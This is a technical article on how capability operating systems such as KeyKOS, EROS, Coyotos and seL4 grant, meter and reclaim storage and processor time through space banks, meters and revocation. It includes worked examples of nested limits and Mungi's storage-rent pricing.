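# Space banks and meters: granting, metering and reclaiming compute, storage and money by capability

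## What it means to grant storage and processor time as capabilities

Tymshare, an American company that sold time on its computers over a network, began developing the KeyKOS operating system in 1975. In KeyKOS, a program can store data or run on the processor only if it holds a grant to do so. The holder of a grant can pass on smaller ones, limit them and withdraw them. Grants of storage come from an object called a space bank, and grants of processor time come from an object called a meter. Both address an old problem with shared machines, which is how to let a program use resources without letting it use all of them. The same problem arises with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and that use computing resources and spend money as they work.

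### Accounts and grants

On most computers, a program can use the machine's resources because of who started it. Every program a user starts runs under that user's account, and the kernel (the part of the operating system that has full control of the hardware) supplies disk space and processor time as the program asks for them. An administrator can separately set a disk quota for the account, which the kernel compares with the account's total before it allocates more space. Without a quota, the program can keep taking space until the disk is full.

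Billing traditionally worked the same way. Tymshare ran a modified version of IBM's VM/370 operating system and charged users for processor time, the amount of memory their programs kept busy, and traffic between memory and disk. Bill Frantz, a member of the original KeyKOS team, described these charges in a reply to Schnabel (2019) in *Questions about KeyKOS*, a thread on the cap-talk mailing list. Such a bill records what an account has used, but it does little for a user who wants to give a borrowed program a tenth of the allowance, because the program runs under the user's account and can use the whole allowance.

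KeyKOS does not tie a program's access or resources to an account. *KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1985) lists things that a running program has on other systems but lacks on KeyKOS. A program can't access a directory merely because the directory's owner created the program, and it has no "special scheduling or billing properties" apart from those that come with its meter. A program that hasn't been given a meter doesn't run, because there is no default allowance.

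### Capabilities, processes and keepers

A capability is a token that carries a grant. It names one object and permits certain actions on it. KeyKOS documents call it a key. A program uses an object by sending a message through a capability it holds, and it has no other way to affect anything outside itself. Programs cannot forge capabilities because only the kernel can read or write their bits.

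Two capabilities can refer to the same object but permit different things. One capability to a page of data may allow reading and writing while another allows only reading. Similarly, one capability to a meter lets its holder spend processor time and a stronger one lets its holder add more, so a customer can be allowed to spend time but not to add it.

Programs can copy the capabilities they hold and send the copies to other programs. Copying a capability doesn't increase the amount granted, because the balance is in the object the capability points to. Ten copies of a capability to one meter all draw down the same counter.

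A process is a running program together with the capabilities it holds. KeyKOS calls it a domain, and EROS, the research system that followed it, renamed it a process. A KeyKOS process has sixteen general slots, each holding one capability, and a few special slots, including one for its memory and one for its meter.

The rule applies even to creating a process, whose storage and processor time come from capabilities its creator already holds. The creator gives a system service a capability for a space bank, and the service builds the process from that bank's storage. The new process has no memory, no meter and nothing to handle its errors. Its creator then puts the program's code into some storage, installs that storage as the process's memory, and places a capability for a meter in the meter slot. The process cannot execute any instructions while the meter slot is empty.

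When a process reaches a state that the kernel has no rule for, such as running out of time on its meter or touching memory that isn't there, the kernel calls a keeper. A keeper is an ordinary program whose capability someone has placed in the keeper slot of the affected object. Processes, memory segments and meters all have such a slot. The kernel's message includes a capability with full control over the object and another for restarting the stopped process, so a keeper can top up a meter and let the process continue without the process detecting the interruption. Hardy's reason for this arrangement is that it keeps policy out of the kernel. Two customers on one machine can have different rules for what happens when time runs out, without approval from the operating system's author.

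### One store for everything

KeyKOS stores data in pages of 4,096 bytes and capabilities in nodes of sixteen. Files, program memory and the saved state of processes and meters all consist of pages and nodes. Keeping data and capabilities separate makes capabilities hard to forge but less convenient to use. Shapiro (2025), in *Hardware Coyotos variant*, calls it a painful limitation that KeyKOS programs could not put capabilities in main memory and pass them as ordinary parameters. EROS and its successors added pages for capabilities largely for that reason.

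All of these pages and nodes are stored on disk. Main memory is a cache, into which the kernel copies whatever a program is currently using, and programs cannot tell the difference. This is called a single-level store. In *Design Evolution of the EROS Single-Level Store*, Shapiro and Adams (2002) explain the idea by imagining a machine that never crashed. It would need no file system, since the entire disk could serve as an extension of memory.

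Every few minutes, KeyKOS saves a consistent snapshot of everything, including running processes, and after a crash it restarts from the latest one. At the UniForum trade show in 1990, the developers unplugged the system on request. Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues report in *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* that it was working again within 30 seconds of the power's return, with its windows as they had been.

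In a single-level store, one limit covers everything a program can keep, because files and memory don't have separate pools. The limit applies to disk space and doesn't guarantee how much of the program will be in fast memory at any moment. A restart on an ordinary system ends every running program and frees its memory, but a KeyKOS process continues after a restart and keeps its storage until something explicitly demolishes it.

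### Where the design came from

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described capabilities for operating systems in 1965, the first date in the chronology in the cap-talk thread *Comparing capability systems*. A few years later, a group at Berkeley used capabilities to ration a machine's resources in Cal TSS, a system that ran on a Control Data 6400. *Reflections on an Operating System Design* (Lampson and Sturgis, 1976) dates the system's design from June 1968 and its end, when the money ran out, from November 1971. One of the group's founding principles was that every use of a resource should be chargeable to a specific user.

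The allocation block implemented this principle. A program that wanted to create anything, whether a file or a process, had to present an allocation block with enough free space, and the kernel deducted the space used. Each block kept a list of the objects that depended on it, so its holder could delete them one by one and recover their space. Blocks themselves depended on other blocks, in a tree whose root held all the system's resources. A memo listed in the Computer History Museum's *CAL TSS Archive* shows that the team was still working on allocation-block operations in the spring of 1970. The allocation block preceded the space bank and the meter by several years, and its designers meant it to serve the purposes of both.

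Bomberger and colleagues give three commercial requirements that led Tymshare to start the project in 1975: more accurate accounting than any existing system offered, service around the clock, and enough security for customers who distrusted one another to share a machine. A draft timeline from the Computer History Museum (2004) dates Tymshare's first IBM machine, a 370/158, to the same year. The project was first called Gnosis, according to the *KeyKOS Documentation* put online by Agorics, a company that later licensed the system.

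Sources differ on when KeyKOS went into service. Agorics says it was in production in 1981, and Shapiro and Adams say it ran applications from 1980. Hardy, who helped design it, and Bomberger and colleagues give January 1983, on an IBM 4341. The 1983 date is preferable because the builders' own accounts give it and are more specific, though the earlier dates may refer to trial use.

McDonnell Douglas acquired Tymshare in 1984. In 1985 a new company, Key Logic, took over development of KeyKOS, and it later rewrote the kernel in C and moved it to Motorola processors. Frantz recalls that KeyKOS ran only custom applications that had a whole real or virtual machine to themselves, so accounting by meter saw little use. Agorics, however, describes the first deployment as a credit-card server that supported other applications at the same time. Neither account mentions meters dividing a processor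 among rival customers, which is what Tymshare had wanted them for.

EROS took over the KeyKOS storage design in 1991. Its developers revised that design in 1997 and began rebuilding it in 2001, and a year later Shapiro and Adams wrote that EROS was not yet running application code. CapROS (2005) describes itself as the continuation of EROS, led by Charles Landau, who had worked on KeyKOS. Jonathan Shapiro, the designer of EROS, went on to Coyotos. In *ELF keepers*, Shapiro (2025) concedes that much of his group's work on Coyotos was never made public before the work stopped. It may have resumed, since the index of *cap talk* lists a thread he started in June 2026 with a Coyotos update.

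*SoK* (2026), a survey of six decades of capability operating systems, reports no consensus even on what capabilities in these systems are for. Granting resources is one of several proposed purposes, and most of the literature deals more with protecting data.

### Five tests

A scheme that grants disk pages, processor time or dollars must pass five tests before anyone can rely on it to limit how much a program uses.

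1. No program uses anything without a grant. For example, a process with an empty meter slot executes nothing.
2. A group cannot exceed its joint limit. A department with 256 pages can promise 100 to each of four teams, and the four together still stop at 256.
3. Use counts against the right party. When a compiler works for ten customers, each of them pays for his own compilation.
4. The grantor can take back what is unspent. A job receives an hour of processor time, finishes in ten minutes, and the other fifty return to whoever gave them.
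5. No other source of supply escapes the count. If the kernel stores unread messages for free, a program can fill memory by writing to a process that never reads.

Cal TSS did well on some of these and badly on others. It accounted for storage carefully. *A Postmortem for a Time Sharing System* (Sturgis 1974, in the web version prepared by McJones 1998) explains that an allocation block recorded space multiplied by time, so holding a lot of storage briefly could result in the same charge as holding a little for longer. The part of the system that managed the disk sometimes needed to borrow a user's space. A special operation then moved the space to another block, while the charge stayed with the user for whom the disk system was working.

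Lampson and Sturgis describe the allocation block as the authority to use both space and processor time, and they list an operation, "transfer funds", for moving either from one block to another. Sturgis's thesis, however, reports that the team installed a meter for processor time but never installed the rationing, so the system could report how much time a program had used but could not stop it from using more. This may not have hurt much in practice, since the machine ran short of storage, at about 15 users, long before it ran short of processor cycles. Billing also had a small gap. Every object took up a slot in a table inside the kernel, and a meter counted the slots, but the accounting system never read that meter.

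The KeyKOS kernel prevents that kind of leak by not allocating storage dynamically while it runs and not holding messages in transit, as Bomberger and colleagues explain. If the receiver isn't ready, the sender waits, so a program can get stuck behind another that won't answer. In the cap-talk thread that Schnabel began, Shapiro considers this an opening for denial of service that is hard to close without some form of message that doesn't block the sender.

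Tymshare planned to have meters charge for main memory, on the same principles as its VM/370 billing, but Frantz says the team had not implemented this. A program that kept all its pages busy in memory therefore paid nothing extra, on machines that could hold at most 16 megabytes.

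## Granting and limiting storage with a space bank

Tymshare's developers never finished implementing charges for main memory, but KeyKOS did count the disk space that programs used. A program gets each page or node from a space bank, an ordinary process outside the kernel that keeps the count.

### Buying a page

The KeyKOS documents describe allocation as buying and selling. The kernel manages a fixed number of pages and nodes, and an operator can add more only by attaching more disks. Pages and nodes come in ranges, and a capability called a range key gives control over one range. Its holder can ask the kernel for a capability to any page or node in the range, or have the kernel cancel every capability to one of them. Anyone with a range key could reach all the data in its range, so only the bank holds one.

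Hardy describes what happens when a program buys a node:

1. The program sends the bank a message asking for a node.
2. The bank selects a node that nobody is using.
3. It uses its range key to create a capability for that node.
4. It records that the node is in use.
5. It clears the node by putting a null capability, which permits nothing, in each of the sixteen slots.
6. It returns the new capability to the program.

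Buying a page works the same way, except that the bank fills the page with zeros. Afterwards, only the bank and the buyer hold capabilities to the new storage.

The bank has to clear the storage because an earlier owner may have left data in it. An uncleared node would be worse than an uncleared page, since the capabilities in it would let the buyer do whatever the earlier owner could do with them. When a program sells a page back, the kernel replaces every copy of the page's capability with a null one, so the seller can't keep using a page that no longer counts against it.

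In a single-level store, a bank's limit applies to disk space. Shapiro (2005), in *Re: space banks and DMA*, explained this to a developer who assumed that an EROS bank allocated main memory. He mentions a design for handling programs' working sets (the pages they are actively using), but his group never completely implemented it.

### Sub-banks and the processes built from them

The prime bank is at the top of the system and has access to the range keys. All other banks are sub-banks, which a program creates by sending a request to a bank it already holds. Hardy describes the new bank as if it bought its material from the one above it. A sub-bank can have its own limit and sub-banks, so the banks form a tree. Each allocation counts against the bank that received the request and every bank above it.

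A program can keep a bank solely to create sub-banks for other programs, as Frantz points out in the cap-talk thread that Schnabel began. This lets a manager divide up a storage allowance without using any of it.

A service called a domain creator builds each new process, using nodes from a bank supplied by whoever requested the process. The process can be small because processes that run the same code can share one read-only copy of it. According to Hardy, simple KeyKOS objects take 200 to 700 bytes of disk space each.

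A larger program can start from a shared copy of existing memory and take a new page from its bank only when it changes a shared one. The storage it takes from the bank is then proportional to the number of pages it has modified, so the bank's count grows while the program runs. The first write to a shared page triggers the keeper of that memory, which requests a new page to hold the changed copy. If the bank refuses, the program remains stopped at that instruction until the keeper finds storage elsewhere or gives up.

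EROS uses banks for units smaller than a whole program. Shapiro and Adams report that each dynamically created object, such as a process's memory, typically has at least one bank of its own. In *Re: EROS/Coyotos address spaces* (2005), a message to a GNU mailing list, Shapiro says he and Landau agreed that year to merge the domain creator's job into the bank, to make creating a process simpler and faster. He adds that a process's storage returns to the system only when someone destroys its bank, not when the process exits.

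### Placement on disk in EROS

KeyKOS banks could already set limits and, with a single request, reclaim everything allocated from them, and EROS inherited both features. Shapiro and Adams also describe in detail how a bank decides where on the disk each page goes.

In EROS, every page and node has an object identifier that determines its location on disk. When a program requests a page or node, the bank chooses the identifier and the kernel allocates that object. The kernel therefore has no allocation policy, but it has to trust the bank. If the bank named a page already in use, the kernel would give the same storage to two programs.

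The original layout, which came from KeyKOS, set aside some parts of the disk for pages and others for nodes. Whoever formatted the disk had to guess how many of each the system would need, and the EROS developers were constantly changing the guess. In their revised layout, a page-sized piece of disk can hold either one page or several nodes, and the kernel converts it when the bank requests the other type.

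Placement matters because a disk reads neighbouring data much faster than scattered data. If the bank gave each request the next free identifier, programs requesting pages at the same time would have their pages interleaved. Giving each sub-bank its own extents, each a run of 64 consecutive pages, would keep a program's data together. But the bank can't detect when a program has finished requesting pages, so on average half of each sub-bank's last extent, or 32 pages, would stay reserved and empty. For ten thousand sub-banks, that is about 1.3 gigabytes.

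The EROS bank instead keeps about 128 extents open and uses a hash to spread the sub-banks across them. A sub-bank usually gets consecutive pages, and other sub-banks assigned to the same extent can use the pages it leaves. When an extent is full, the bank opens another. If the disk is nearly full, the bank takes any free page from the open extents. Two busy sub-banks can share an extent, which Shapiro and Adams say they had not found to be a problem. This is their impression as builders, not a measured result, because their paper covers only design.

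EROS organises a program's memory as a tree of nodes with pages at the ends, so the kernel may have to read several nodes to find one page. The bank also puts nodes that a program allocates one after another into the same piece of disk, so the kernel can usually fetch all the nodes on the path in a single read.

The bank must also record every page it has allocated so that it can reclaim them all later. It stores one entry for each extent, with a bitmap marking which of the extent's pages it has allocated to the sub-bank. A separate entry for each page would take a lot of room, since the identifier alone is 64 bits long.

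All the banks in the tree run inside one server process. The server's record for each sub-bank includes its limits, the trees that list its pages and nodes, and a pointer to the bank above it.

### Three sub-banks under one limit

Suppose a department has a bank with a limit of 1,000 pages. Its manager creates sub-banks A, B and C with limits of 600, 600 and 400, and gives each to a different program. The programs then make these requests:

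| Request | Count in A (limit 600) | Count in B (limit 600) | Count in C (limit 400) | Department's count (limit 1,000) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 pages from A | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | granted |
| 450 pages from B | 500 | 450 | 0 | 950 | granted |
| 60 pages from C | 500 | 450 | 0 | 950 | refused |

The last request would leave C far below its own limit but bring the department's count to 1,010. If the program requests its pages one at a time, as EROS banks allocate them, the bank grants 50 and refuses the next one.

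The programs can't get past the department's limit by working together. To prove this, let *n*(*b*) be the number of pages bought from bank *b* or any bank below it, minus those sold back, and let *L*(*b*) be the limit of *b*. A purchase of *k* pages from *b* succeeds only if *n*(*a*) + *k* ≤ *L*(*a*) for *a* = *b* and for every bank *a* above *b*. A successful purchase adds *k* to each of those counts *n*(*a*).

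Every bank's count, including a new sub-bank's, starts at zero, which is within its limit. A purchase succeeds only if it leaves each count within its limit, and selling a page only lowers counts. No other operation changes a count, so *n*(*b*) ≤ *L*(*b*) holds for every bank after any sequence of operations.

The programs cannot get around the department's limit by cooperating. They can copy page capabilities to one another, but those pages are already counted. They can lend each other their banks, but a page bought through A counts against A and the department, whoever sent the request. Any sub-banks they create are below the department's bank, so purchases from them must pass the same check.

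The limits of the sub-banks don't bind the programs as tightly. If the other two programs have bought nothing, C's program can buy its 400 pages, then borrow A and buy another 600, for a total of 1,000. Borrowing B as well won't let it buy more. A sub-bank's limit controls how much can be bought through it, no matter who is buying, so cooperating programs can divide the total among themselves as they like. A manager who wants to hold C's program to 400 pages must also prevent the others from passing capabilities to it.

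The proof depends on the bank counting correctly and having sole control of the range keys. It also covers only pages bought through the department's bank. If one of the programs holds a capability for another department's bank, the pages it buys there count against the other department.

EROS also left some storage uncounted. The server keeps a record of each sub-bank in its own memory, which counts against no bank, and Shapiro acknowledged in 2005 that programs could use that memory up. Only the small object that serves as the sub-bank's capability is counted. It comes out of the new bank's own storage and counts against every bank above. Shapiro proposed storing each record in storage belonging to the bank it describes. He hadn't done it because the code would be complicated, particularly as the bank is too low in the system to have a handler for its own memory faults.

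EROS banks have separate, optional limits for pages and nodes. In the revised layout, both come out of the same disk space, so a grantor who limits a program's pages but forgets to limit its nodes could let it fill the disk with nodes.

### Strict division or overcommitment

The manager in the example overcommitted the department's bank, because limits of 600, 600 and 400 pages add up to 1,600. The manager could instead have divided the bank strictly, with limits that add up to no more than 1,000. Keeping the same proportions would have given A and B 375 pages each and C 250. C's request for 60 pages would then have succeeded whatever the other programs did, but A's program would have had to stop at 375 pages even when nobody else was using the rest.

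If the sub-banks' limits together exceed the limit above them by *E* pages, each sub-bank is guaranteed only its own limit minus *E*, or nothing if *E* is larger. That is what remains when the other sub-banks have bought as many pages as they can. In the example *E* is 600, so none of the three is guaranteed a single page. With limits of 450, 450 and 300, *E* is 200, and the guaranteed amounts are 250, 250 and 100 pages. These figures assume that nobody buys directly from the department's bank.

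KeyKOS seems to have allowed overcommitted banks, although the evidence is indirect. In Schnabel's thread, Matt Rice recalls that an online description of KeyKOS space banks discusses over-allocation. Mark Miller, who knew the system from reading and discussion, confirms that meters allowed it and compares it to fractional reserve banking, where a bank promises depositors more than it has on hand. However, Bomberger and colleagues describe a department's one-megabyte bank as holding 256 page capabilities, which sounds as if those pages had been set aside.

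Overcommitting the limits of banks is safer than the overcommitment common in other operating systems, where a program can receive memory that doesn't exist yet and fail later when it tries to use it. A KeyKOS purchase takes a real block of disk immediately, so a shortage causes a refused purchase and doesn't affect pages already bought. The exception is memory that a program shares until it writes to it, where a shortage can appear during a computation. The design documents of capOS, another capability system, describe a stricter rule for main memory. A process can create memory only if the system can charge it to a real budget, and reserving a range of addresses uses a separate quota that doesn't guarantee storage.

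Overcommitment also leaks information. When the bank refuses to sell 60 pages to C's program, the refusal reveals to that program that the others have bought more than 940. The program using A could use this to send C's program a message, selling ten pages to signal a one and keeping them to signal a zero. C's program reads the message by repeatedly trying to buy 60 pages and selling back any it gets. This is a covert channel, a way of communicating through something not meant for communication. Strict division closes this channel, because whether C's program can buy pages then depends only on its own purchases.

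The KeyKOS designers considered covert channels. Frantz says the prime bank could use several range keys to keep programs' storage on different disk drives, partly to reduce some of these channels. Bomberger and colleagues would have given each security class its own master bank in a system meeting B3, a high grade in the US government's security ratings of the time.

Whichever policy a grantor chooses, someone has to guess how much storage a program needs. In Coyotos, a client supplies the bank from which a service allocates on its behalf. Shapiro (2005), in *Re: Approaches to storage allocation*, quotes Neal Walfield, another developer on the mailing list, asking how the client should decide the size of that bank. Walfield accepted that no limit may be necessary when the client depends on the object anyway, since refusing storage would hurt the client too. In other cases, overcommitment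 makes a bad guess less harmful, because a grantor can set generous limits on the sub-banks and rely on the limit of the bank above them to protect everyone else.

### How deep to nest

Any program that receives a bank can create sub-banks under it, so no single party decides how deep the tree becomes. The amount a program can allocate is the smallest remaining allowance on the path from its bank to the top. In the example, a new sub-bank under C with a limit of 300 pages could still allocate only 50. A program several levels down therefore can't tell from its own limit how much storage it will get.

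A creator can control each program's storage separately by giving it a bank with its own limit, and that program can do the same for the programs it starts. This requires more checking, since a purchase five levels below the prime bank must be checked at the sub-bank and at each bank above it. If every bank were a separate process, each page would require a chain of messages, and programs buy storage frequently. In EROS, the server can follow pointers from one record to the next instead.

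The first version of the EROS space bank searched the map of free disk space on every purchase. Each search pushed other data out of the processor's cache, and reloading that data took longer than the rest of the purchase. Keeping extents open reduced the number of searches.

### Pages held or pages multiplied by time

A bank counts the pages a program currently holds, regardless of how long it has held them. Schnabel asked whether Tymshare sold a fixed amount of storage or an amount multiplied by time. Miller replied that KeyKOS had no built-in unit of storage multiplied by time, but that a program could create one by renting out storage until it decided to evict the tenant. With space banks, such a program could give each customer a sub-bank, record how many pages the customer held and for how long, and destroy the sub-bank at the end of the lease. The allocation blocks in Cal TSS had a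 built-in charge for storage over time.

A program that can hold at most *L* pages for *T* hours can't use more than *L* × *T* page-hours, but a budget of page-hours doesn't limit how many pages a program holds at once. With 1,000 page-hours, a program could hold 1,000 pages for an hour or a million pages for 3.6 seconds, enough to fill a four-gigabyte disk. A system that charges by the page-hour therefore still needs a limit on pages to protect other programs from a sudden shortage. A limit on pages alone, though, gives a program no reason to sell back pages it has stopped using.

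A process that runs out of processor time stops and uses no more. But data keep taking up space after their page-hours run out, so someone has to pay for more page-hours or delete the data.

Neither measure counts disk traffic. If a program continually rewrites its 100 pages, each of the system's periodic snapshots has to write them to disk again, but the bank's count stays at 100.

### The space bank in Coyotos

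EROS keeps all its banks in one server, whose records must fit in its own virtual memory, and this limits how large the system can grow. Shapiro and Adams estimated in 2002 that the design would be adequate on Intel's x86 processors until the attached disks exceeded 2.6 terabytes. In his 2005 message about address spaces, Shapiro called it good enough for several hundred terabytes. He didn't explain the difference, and the earlier figure is more useful because it applies to a named type of processor. That figure is now small, since a single disk drive can hold 20 terabytes.

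The problem came up again in March 2026, when Shapiro was working out how to move Coyotos from 32-bit to 64-bit processors. He wrote in the cap-talk thread *64bit Coyotos might be a SASOS* (Shapiro, 2026) that without endpoints a single process probably couldn't serve enough objects for a 64-bit system. "The most critical problem will be the space bank," he added.

A server that manages many objects has to know which one each message is for. In KeyKOS, a capability to a process carries an eight-bit value that the process receives with each message, which is enough to tell 256 callers or objects apart. The EROS bank server needs to distinguish far more, because it may have a separate bank for every process and every file, so it creates an extra object for each sub-bank to act as its capability. Coyotos would use endpoints, small kernel objects through which callers reach a process, for a similar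 purpose. The number of objects one process could serve would then no longer depend on a small field in the capability.

Shapiro's remark is therefore about scale and amounts to an argument for keeping endpoints. He didn't question how banks count storage or enforce limits.

The same thread raised a difficulty for the bank's choice of identifiers. Shapiro noted that a one-terabyte store contains about 268 million pages, and that a background cleanup that scanned a whole 64-bit address space would be too slow. Another participant thought full passes over a store could work but estimated that one would take 40 to 70 hours on a 20-terabyte drive. Until a pass is complete, old capabilities may still refer to storage that a program has sold, so the system might have to delay reusing that storage's identifiers. The participant suggested that the bank could take this into account when choosing which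 pages to sell, though he wasn't sure he would want to use such a system.

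## Taking storage back

A bank's limit stops a program from taking more storage but doesn't recover what the program already has. The program can sell storage back one page or node at a time, or whoever controls the bank can reclaim everything ever bought from the bank with a single request.

### Selling a page and destroying a bank

When a program returns a page to its space bank, the bank has the kernel cancel every capability to the page, which then stops counting against that bank and the banks above it. This depends on the program working correctly and returning storage it could keep.

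Reclaiming a whole bank doesn't require the program's cooperation. In EROS, destroying a bank also destroys every bank below it, as Shapiro explained in 2005. A program therefore can't keep storage by moving it into a sub-bank or by building another process out of it. Storage the program allocated from an unrelated bank is unaffected.

A gentler option is also possible, which is to destroy the bank but pass ownership of its storage to the bank above. The data survive and the programs keep running, but from then on only someone who controls the higher bank can reclaim the storage. *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004), a set of lecture slides, describes both this option and destroying the storage along with the bank.

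An exiting process cannot return its storage by destroying its own bank and then report its exit code, because destroying the bank also destroys the memory containing the instructions that would send the report. In EROS, the process therefore makes one last request to the process creator, the service that builds processes. The creator destroys the process and its bank, and sends the exit code to the process named in the request.

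The EROS bank reuses recently freed pages as soon as it can, because they are still in main memory and reusing them saves disk traffic. It leaves older freed pages alone for as long as possible, so that the rest of their extent may become free too.

### How old capabilities stop working

Programs may have stored copies of a page's capability in nodes anywhere on the disk, and it would be far too slow for the kernel to read every node to find them after each sale. Hardy says that replacing old capabilities with null ones is efficient, and Shapiro and Adams describe an efficient method for doing it.

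In EROS, every page and node has a version number, and every capability carries the version its object had when the bank issued the capability. Suppose three programs hold capabilities to a page at version 7. When the bank takes the page back, the version becomes 8, which voids all three capabilities without the kernel having to find them. The next program to receive the page gets a capability marked 8.

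EROS took its original disk layout from the published KeyKOS design, so KeyKOS probably used version numbers for the same purpose. A program can't detect the difference, since its old capability stops working in both systems.

The method has several costs:

- **Space in each capability.** The version number takes up 32 of the 128 bits, as the slides by Shapiro, Smith and Farber show.
- **Space on disk.** A page has no spare room for its own version number, so EROS keeps the numbers for 819 pages in one extra page, along with a byte of flags for each. This adds about 0.12 percent.
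- **Disk traffic.** A sale changes the page's entry in that extra page. One of the flags marks a page as containing only zeros, so the kernel doesn't have to write 4,096 zeros to the disk. If a program buys and sells a page between two snapshots, EROS doesn't record the allocation on disk at all.

The version number must never go down, or an old capability might match again. This matters when EROS converts a piece of disk between nodes and pages. If the piece held nodes, the new page takes the highest version among them. If it held a page, each new node starts with the page's version.

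Version numbers alone are not enough to take back a page that programs are using. While a capability is in use, the kernel rewrites it to point directly at the copy of the page in main memory. The kernel also enters the page's location in tables that the processor consults on every memory access. It has to remove these pointers and table entries when it takes the page back. Shapiro's slides show that EROS tracks which table entries depend on which nodes, so the kernel can find the entries it needs to remove.

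### One reclamation, step by step

Suppose a formatting program prepares documents and a print program reads them from a one-page buffer. The formatter's bank supplied the buffer, the formatter's address space, and the nodes that make up its process. The print program's process and the rest of its memory came from a different bank. An operator who controls the formatter's bank destroys the bank and its storage.

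The bank server looks up everything it allocated from that bank and from any sub-banks. It has the kernel cancel each page and node, and the counts of the banks above fall. The operator's capability to the bank stops working too, because in EROS the object behind it was allocated from the bank's own storage.

The formatter gets no warning and can't run cleanup code. If the server removes some of the formatter's memory before removing the process, the formatter may briefly fault, and its keeper may receive a call about a process that is about to disappear.

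Other programs may hold capabilities for sending requests to the formatter. In KeyKOS these become null capabilities, which are just capabilities for the number zero. A program that calls one gets an immediate reply and has to notice that the reply isn't what the formatter would have sent.

A program still waiting for the formatter's reply is worse off. In KeyKOS, each call creates a resume key, and the caller stays stopped until someone uses that key. If the formatter held the only copy, nobody can answer the call, and the caller waits until someone with full control over it intervenes.

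The print program keeps running until it next reads the buffer. That reference is now invalid, so the kernel stops the program before the instruction executes and calls the memory segment's keeper, or the process's own keeper if the segment has none. The keeper can put another page in the gap and restart the program, but it can't recover the text. If it supplies a page of zeros, the print program could produce a half-empty document without reporting an error, so cancelling the job would be better.

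The print program can't read whatever the next owner writes in that page, because its capability has the old version number.

Destroying the bank isn't permanent until the system saves its next snapshot. If the machine crashes before then, it restarts with the bank, the formatter and the buffer as they were, and the operator has to destroy the bank again.

### Depending on someone else's storage

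The print program lost its data because of a decision by someone it may never have dealt with, even though it still held the capability. Any program that uses storage from a bank someone else controls runs the same risk.

Keeping a page in existence for as long as anyone is using it moves the problem to whoever pays for the storage. *Resource Management in the Mungi Single-Address-Space Operating System* (Heiser, Lam and Russell, 1997) gives an example from Unix, where a file can have several names, called links, and survives until someone has removed all of them. A malicious user can create links in a private directory to another user's files. If the owner then deletes her own links, the files remain and still count against her quota. She can't find out who is responsible without asking the administrator to search the disk.

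In KeyKOS and EROS, whoever provides a service's storage can always take it back. A carefully designed service must therefore either keep what it needs in its own storage or be able to survive losing it.

A service can keep its own copy of a client's data. This is natural in KeyKOS, where a message carries up to 4,096 bytes, which the kernel copies from the sender to the receiver. Hardy says that programs seldom shared writable memory to communicate. Copying the data takes time, and the copies take up space in the service's own bank, which enough clients could fill.

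Alternatively, the service can use storage that the client supplies and limit the damage when that storage disappears. Hardy gives the example of a compiler that creates a separate process for each compilation. If the storage for each process comes from the client's own bank, a client who destroys the bank loses only that compilation. The compiler must not keep anything there that other clients need, such as a shared index.

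The service must also not get stuck when a client's memory vanishes while the service is sending it a reply. Shapiro, Smith and Farber contrast EROS with L4, another small kernel. When part of the receiver's buffer is missing, L4 waits for a time limit before discarding the data, while EROS discards them at once. The slides give covert channels as the reason, but EROS's rule also prevents a client from holding up a service by destroying its own buffer.

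Shared storage is harder to take back when several parties have contributed it. In 2006, on a mailing list for developers of the GNU Hurd operating system, Bas Wijnen described a group whose members each donate storage. If part of the group's private key is stored in one member's donation, the whole group loses the key when that member leaves and takes the storage back.

Shapiro replied that he had not meant donations to be revocable. Under an extension he was considering, a donation would be exactly as revocable as the donor's own storage, so the only way to withdraw it would be to remove the donor from the system entirely. He conceded that the extension still had serious problems, which was why his group had not built it. For the time being, he preferred to keep different parties' storage separate and opaque, meaning that the supplier of the storage can't inspect its contents.

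This avoids Wijnen's problem by not offering shared donations, so it doesn't help a group that needs them. Wijnen thought the storage had to be durable, which would require support from the system and therefore from the machine's owner. Shapiro didn't want to depend on owners, because he thought most of them couldn't be relied on to administer a machine competently. Neither described a way for a group to own storage jointly without trusting somebody outside the group.

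### Untyped memory in seL4

The seL4 kernel applies a similar idea to main memory. When the machine starts, the kernel keeps the memory it needs and gives the rest to the first process as capabilities to untyped memory, meaning regions that don't yet have a use. The holder of such a capability can turn part of the region into pages, threads, page tables or smaller untyped regions.

The kernel records which capability each new one was derived from, so the capabilities form a tree. When a holder revokes an untyped capability, the kernel deletes every capability derived from it, including those held by other processes. Once the last capability to an object is gone, the kernel destroys the object, unmapping pages and stopping threads. The untyped capability remains, so its holder can reuse the region.

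If the formatter and its buffer came from one untyped region, reclaiming that region would have much the same outcome as in EROS. The formatter would vanish, and the print program would fault when it next read the buffer. Whoever holds the untyped capability can take memory away from any program that relies on it, which is the same hazard as in EROS.

EROS has to void capabilities without finding them, because many are on disk. seL4 keeps capabilities in main memory and deletes them one by one, so revocation takes longer when there are more of them, though the kernel can pause partway through to do other work. Each seL4 slot that holds a capability also stores links for the capability derivation tree, which take up as much room as the capability itself, even if nobody ever revokes anything.

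In return, a holder in seL4 can revoke the copies made from one capability and keep the original. The formatter could take the buffer away from the print program and keep using it. In KeyKOS, selling a page cancels every capability to it, so a program that wants to withdraw only one other program's access must plan ahead. It can put the page in a slot of a node and give the other program access to memory through that node. Emptying the slot later removes the page at once from every address space that reaches it through that slot.

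There is also no bank to keep a count. A one-megabyte region can't produce more than a megabyte of objects, so overcommitment is impossible. The kernel allocates from one end of the region to the other and starts again only when everything made from it is gone. To recover pages individually, an allocator must first split the region into page-sized untyped pieces.

### Rent in Mungi

Mungi, an operating system that Gernot Heiser's group built at the University of New South Wales in the 1990s, charges users rent for storage to encourage them to give it back. All programs share one large address space made up of objects, and anyone who creates an object must name a bank account that will pay for its disk space.

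A background program called the rent collector visits every object, about once a day. It charges each account for the disk space its objects occupy, multiplied by the time since the last charge and the current price. With *u* as the fraction of the disk in use, the price of a page is

*c*(*u*) = 1 + 4*p* · *u*² · exp(*u*/(1 − *u*) − 1)

The administrator chooses *p*, which is the relative increase in rent when the disk is half full. At *u* = 0.5 the exponent is zero and 4*u*² is 1, so the price is 1 + *p*. As the disk fills, *u*/(1 − *u*) grows without limit, and so does the price. These are the prices for two values of *p*:

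| Disk in use | Price with *p* = 0.001 | Price with *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 70% | 1.01 | 1.74 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 6.14 |
| 90% | 10.7 | 967 |

The designers wanted users to be able to ignore the price most of the time, and the price stays nearly flat until the disk is well over half full.

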